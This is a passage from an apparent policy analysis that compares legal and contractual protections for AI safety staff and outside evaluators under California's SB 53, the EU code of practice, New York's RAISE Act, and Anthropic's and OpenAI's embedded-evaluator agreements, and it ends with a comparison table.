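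The protection covers few people and few kinds of disclosure. An engineer outside the safety teams who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection does not extend to disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, which matters to staff who wonder whether OpenAI dismissed a researcher over his contact with METR. A complaint that testing was rushed would count only if it pointed to a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights, but criticised the protections overall.

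### The EU's code and New York's RAISE Act

The EU comes closest to describing what a safety officer's job should be. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

Signatories promise to assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risk, and for checking that the whole system works. They also promise to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code suggests that a board committee oversee risk and that an executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor it. That executive should not also run research or product development.

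This last point bears on OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to put safety and research under one vice president. A company that follows the code's suggested division of jobs can presume that it complies, but companies may comply in other ways. OpenAI may also have given the monitoring job to a different executive. The suggestion still gives safety staff an outside standard to cite when a company merges their team into the one they are supposed to check.

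Signatories also commit not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. This commitment covers more people than SB 53 does but has no detailed rules of proof.

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A safety officer has no such power and can only hope to persuade the Commission to use its own.

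The governor signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, and the law will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revision brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large companies to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

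New York's version is stricter in some ways. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The company must also help pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, file a statement with it, and name three people officials can contact. Bank supervisors have long had staff for this kind of work, while the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI have many other duties.

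But the revised act has no section that protects employees. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reported that a May 2025 version of the bill had one. A safety researcher in New York will therefore have to rely on other laws if the company retaliates.

The department could still add requirements, since it has broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. Requiring a similar post at AI companies would be a natural next step, if the courts agreed that the act allows it.

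### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI reached agreements with its four embedded assessors in November.

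These evaluators provide some of what internal safety staff lack. Anthropic and OpenAI can't fire METR's employees, so those employees risk less by publishing a problem than an internal tester would. The evaluators can also get a warning past a manager who would prefer not to hear it, but none of them can stop a release.

Outside evaluators of AI companies are only partly comparable to bank examiners. A bank cannot refuse an examiner or choose a friendlier one, because the law gives the examiner access, and lying to an examiner can be a crime. An AI company chooses its evaluators and negotiates what they may see. If it dislikes a report, it can offer a narrower agreement next time, or none. An evaluator may therefore soften a criticism to keep its access, perhaps without fully admitting to itself that it is doing so.

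Ending the arrangement would do the companies some harm, because they have announced it publicly, and staff and journalists would ask why METR had left. In the earlier inequality, this raises v, the value of being trusted, but adds little to pL. If a company breaks the agreement, the evaluator might sue, but a court would be more likely to award a modest sum than to order the company to restore access. A small nonprofit would also think hard before suing a company whose models it wants to keep studying.

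However, a contract can give outsiders more access than a law does. Under SB 53, California receives only summaries of the risks a company finds in its internal use of models. Evaluators who work on site probably learn far more, and they know what to look for. Anthropic and OpenAI also set up these arrangements within a few months, while a law might have taken years. But the evaluators have no assurance that they can stay when a company most wants them to leave.

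A company could give them that assurance without waiting for a new law. OpenAI's agreement with California is a kind of contract, but OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's consent. If OpenAI added the evaluators' access to that agreement, it could not quietly withdraw the access after a bad report. Anthropic could offer a similar agreement to a public authority. Both companies say they want outside scrutiny to last, so they would give up little by promising it to someone who can enforce the promise.

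The table compares these positions with the two protected posts in other fields. The New York row shows what the act will provide from January 2027.

| Role | Protection from dismissal | Direct line | Right to information | Power to stop | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection officer | Yes, for doing the job | Top management and the regulator | Yes | No | Large fines for the company |
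| UK bank chief risk officer | Board must approve removal | Board and regulators | Yes | Not by law | Fines or bans for senior managers |
| OpenAI's SSC | None in the agreements | Part of the nonprofit's board; no set meetings with the attorneys general | Chair sees what the company's board sees | Yes, over releases | Court can enforce the California agreement; no set fine |
| AI risk staff in California | Yes, for certain reports | Attorney general; anonymous channel to directors | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation, for the company |
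| AI risk staff under the EU code | Company promises not to retaliate | Authorities; board committee suggested | Company promises access | No; the Commission can restrict a model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, for the company |
| AI risk staff in New York | No | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Company cannot dismiss them, but can let the contract lapse | Can publish, with redactions | By contract | No | None set by law |
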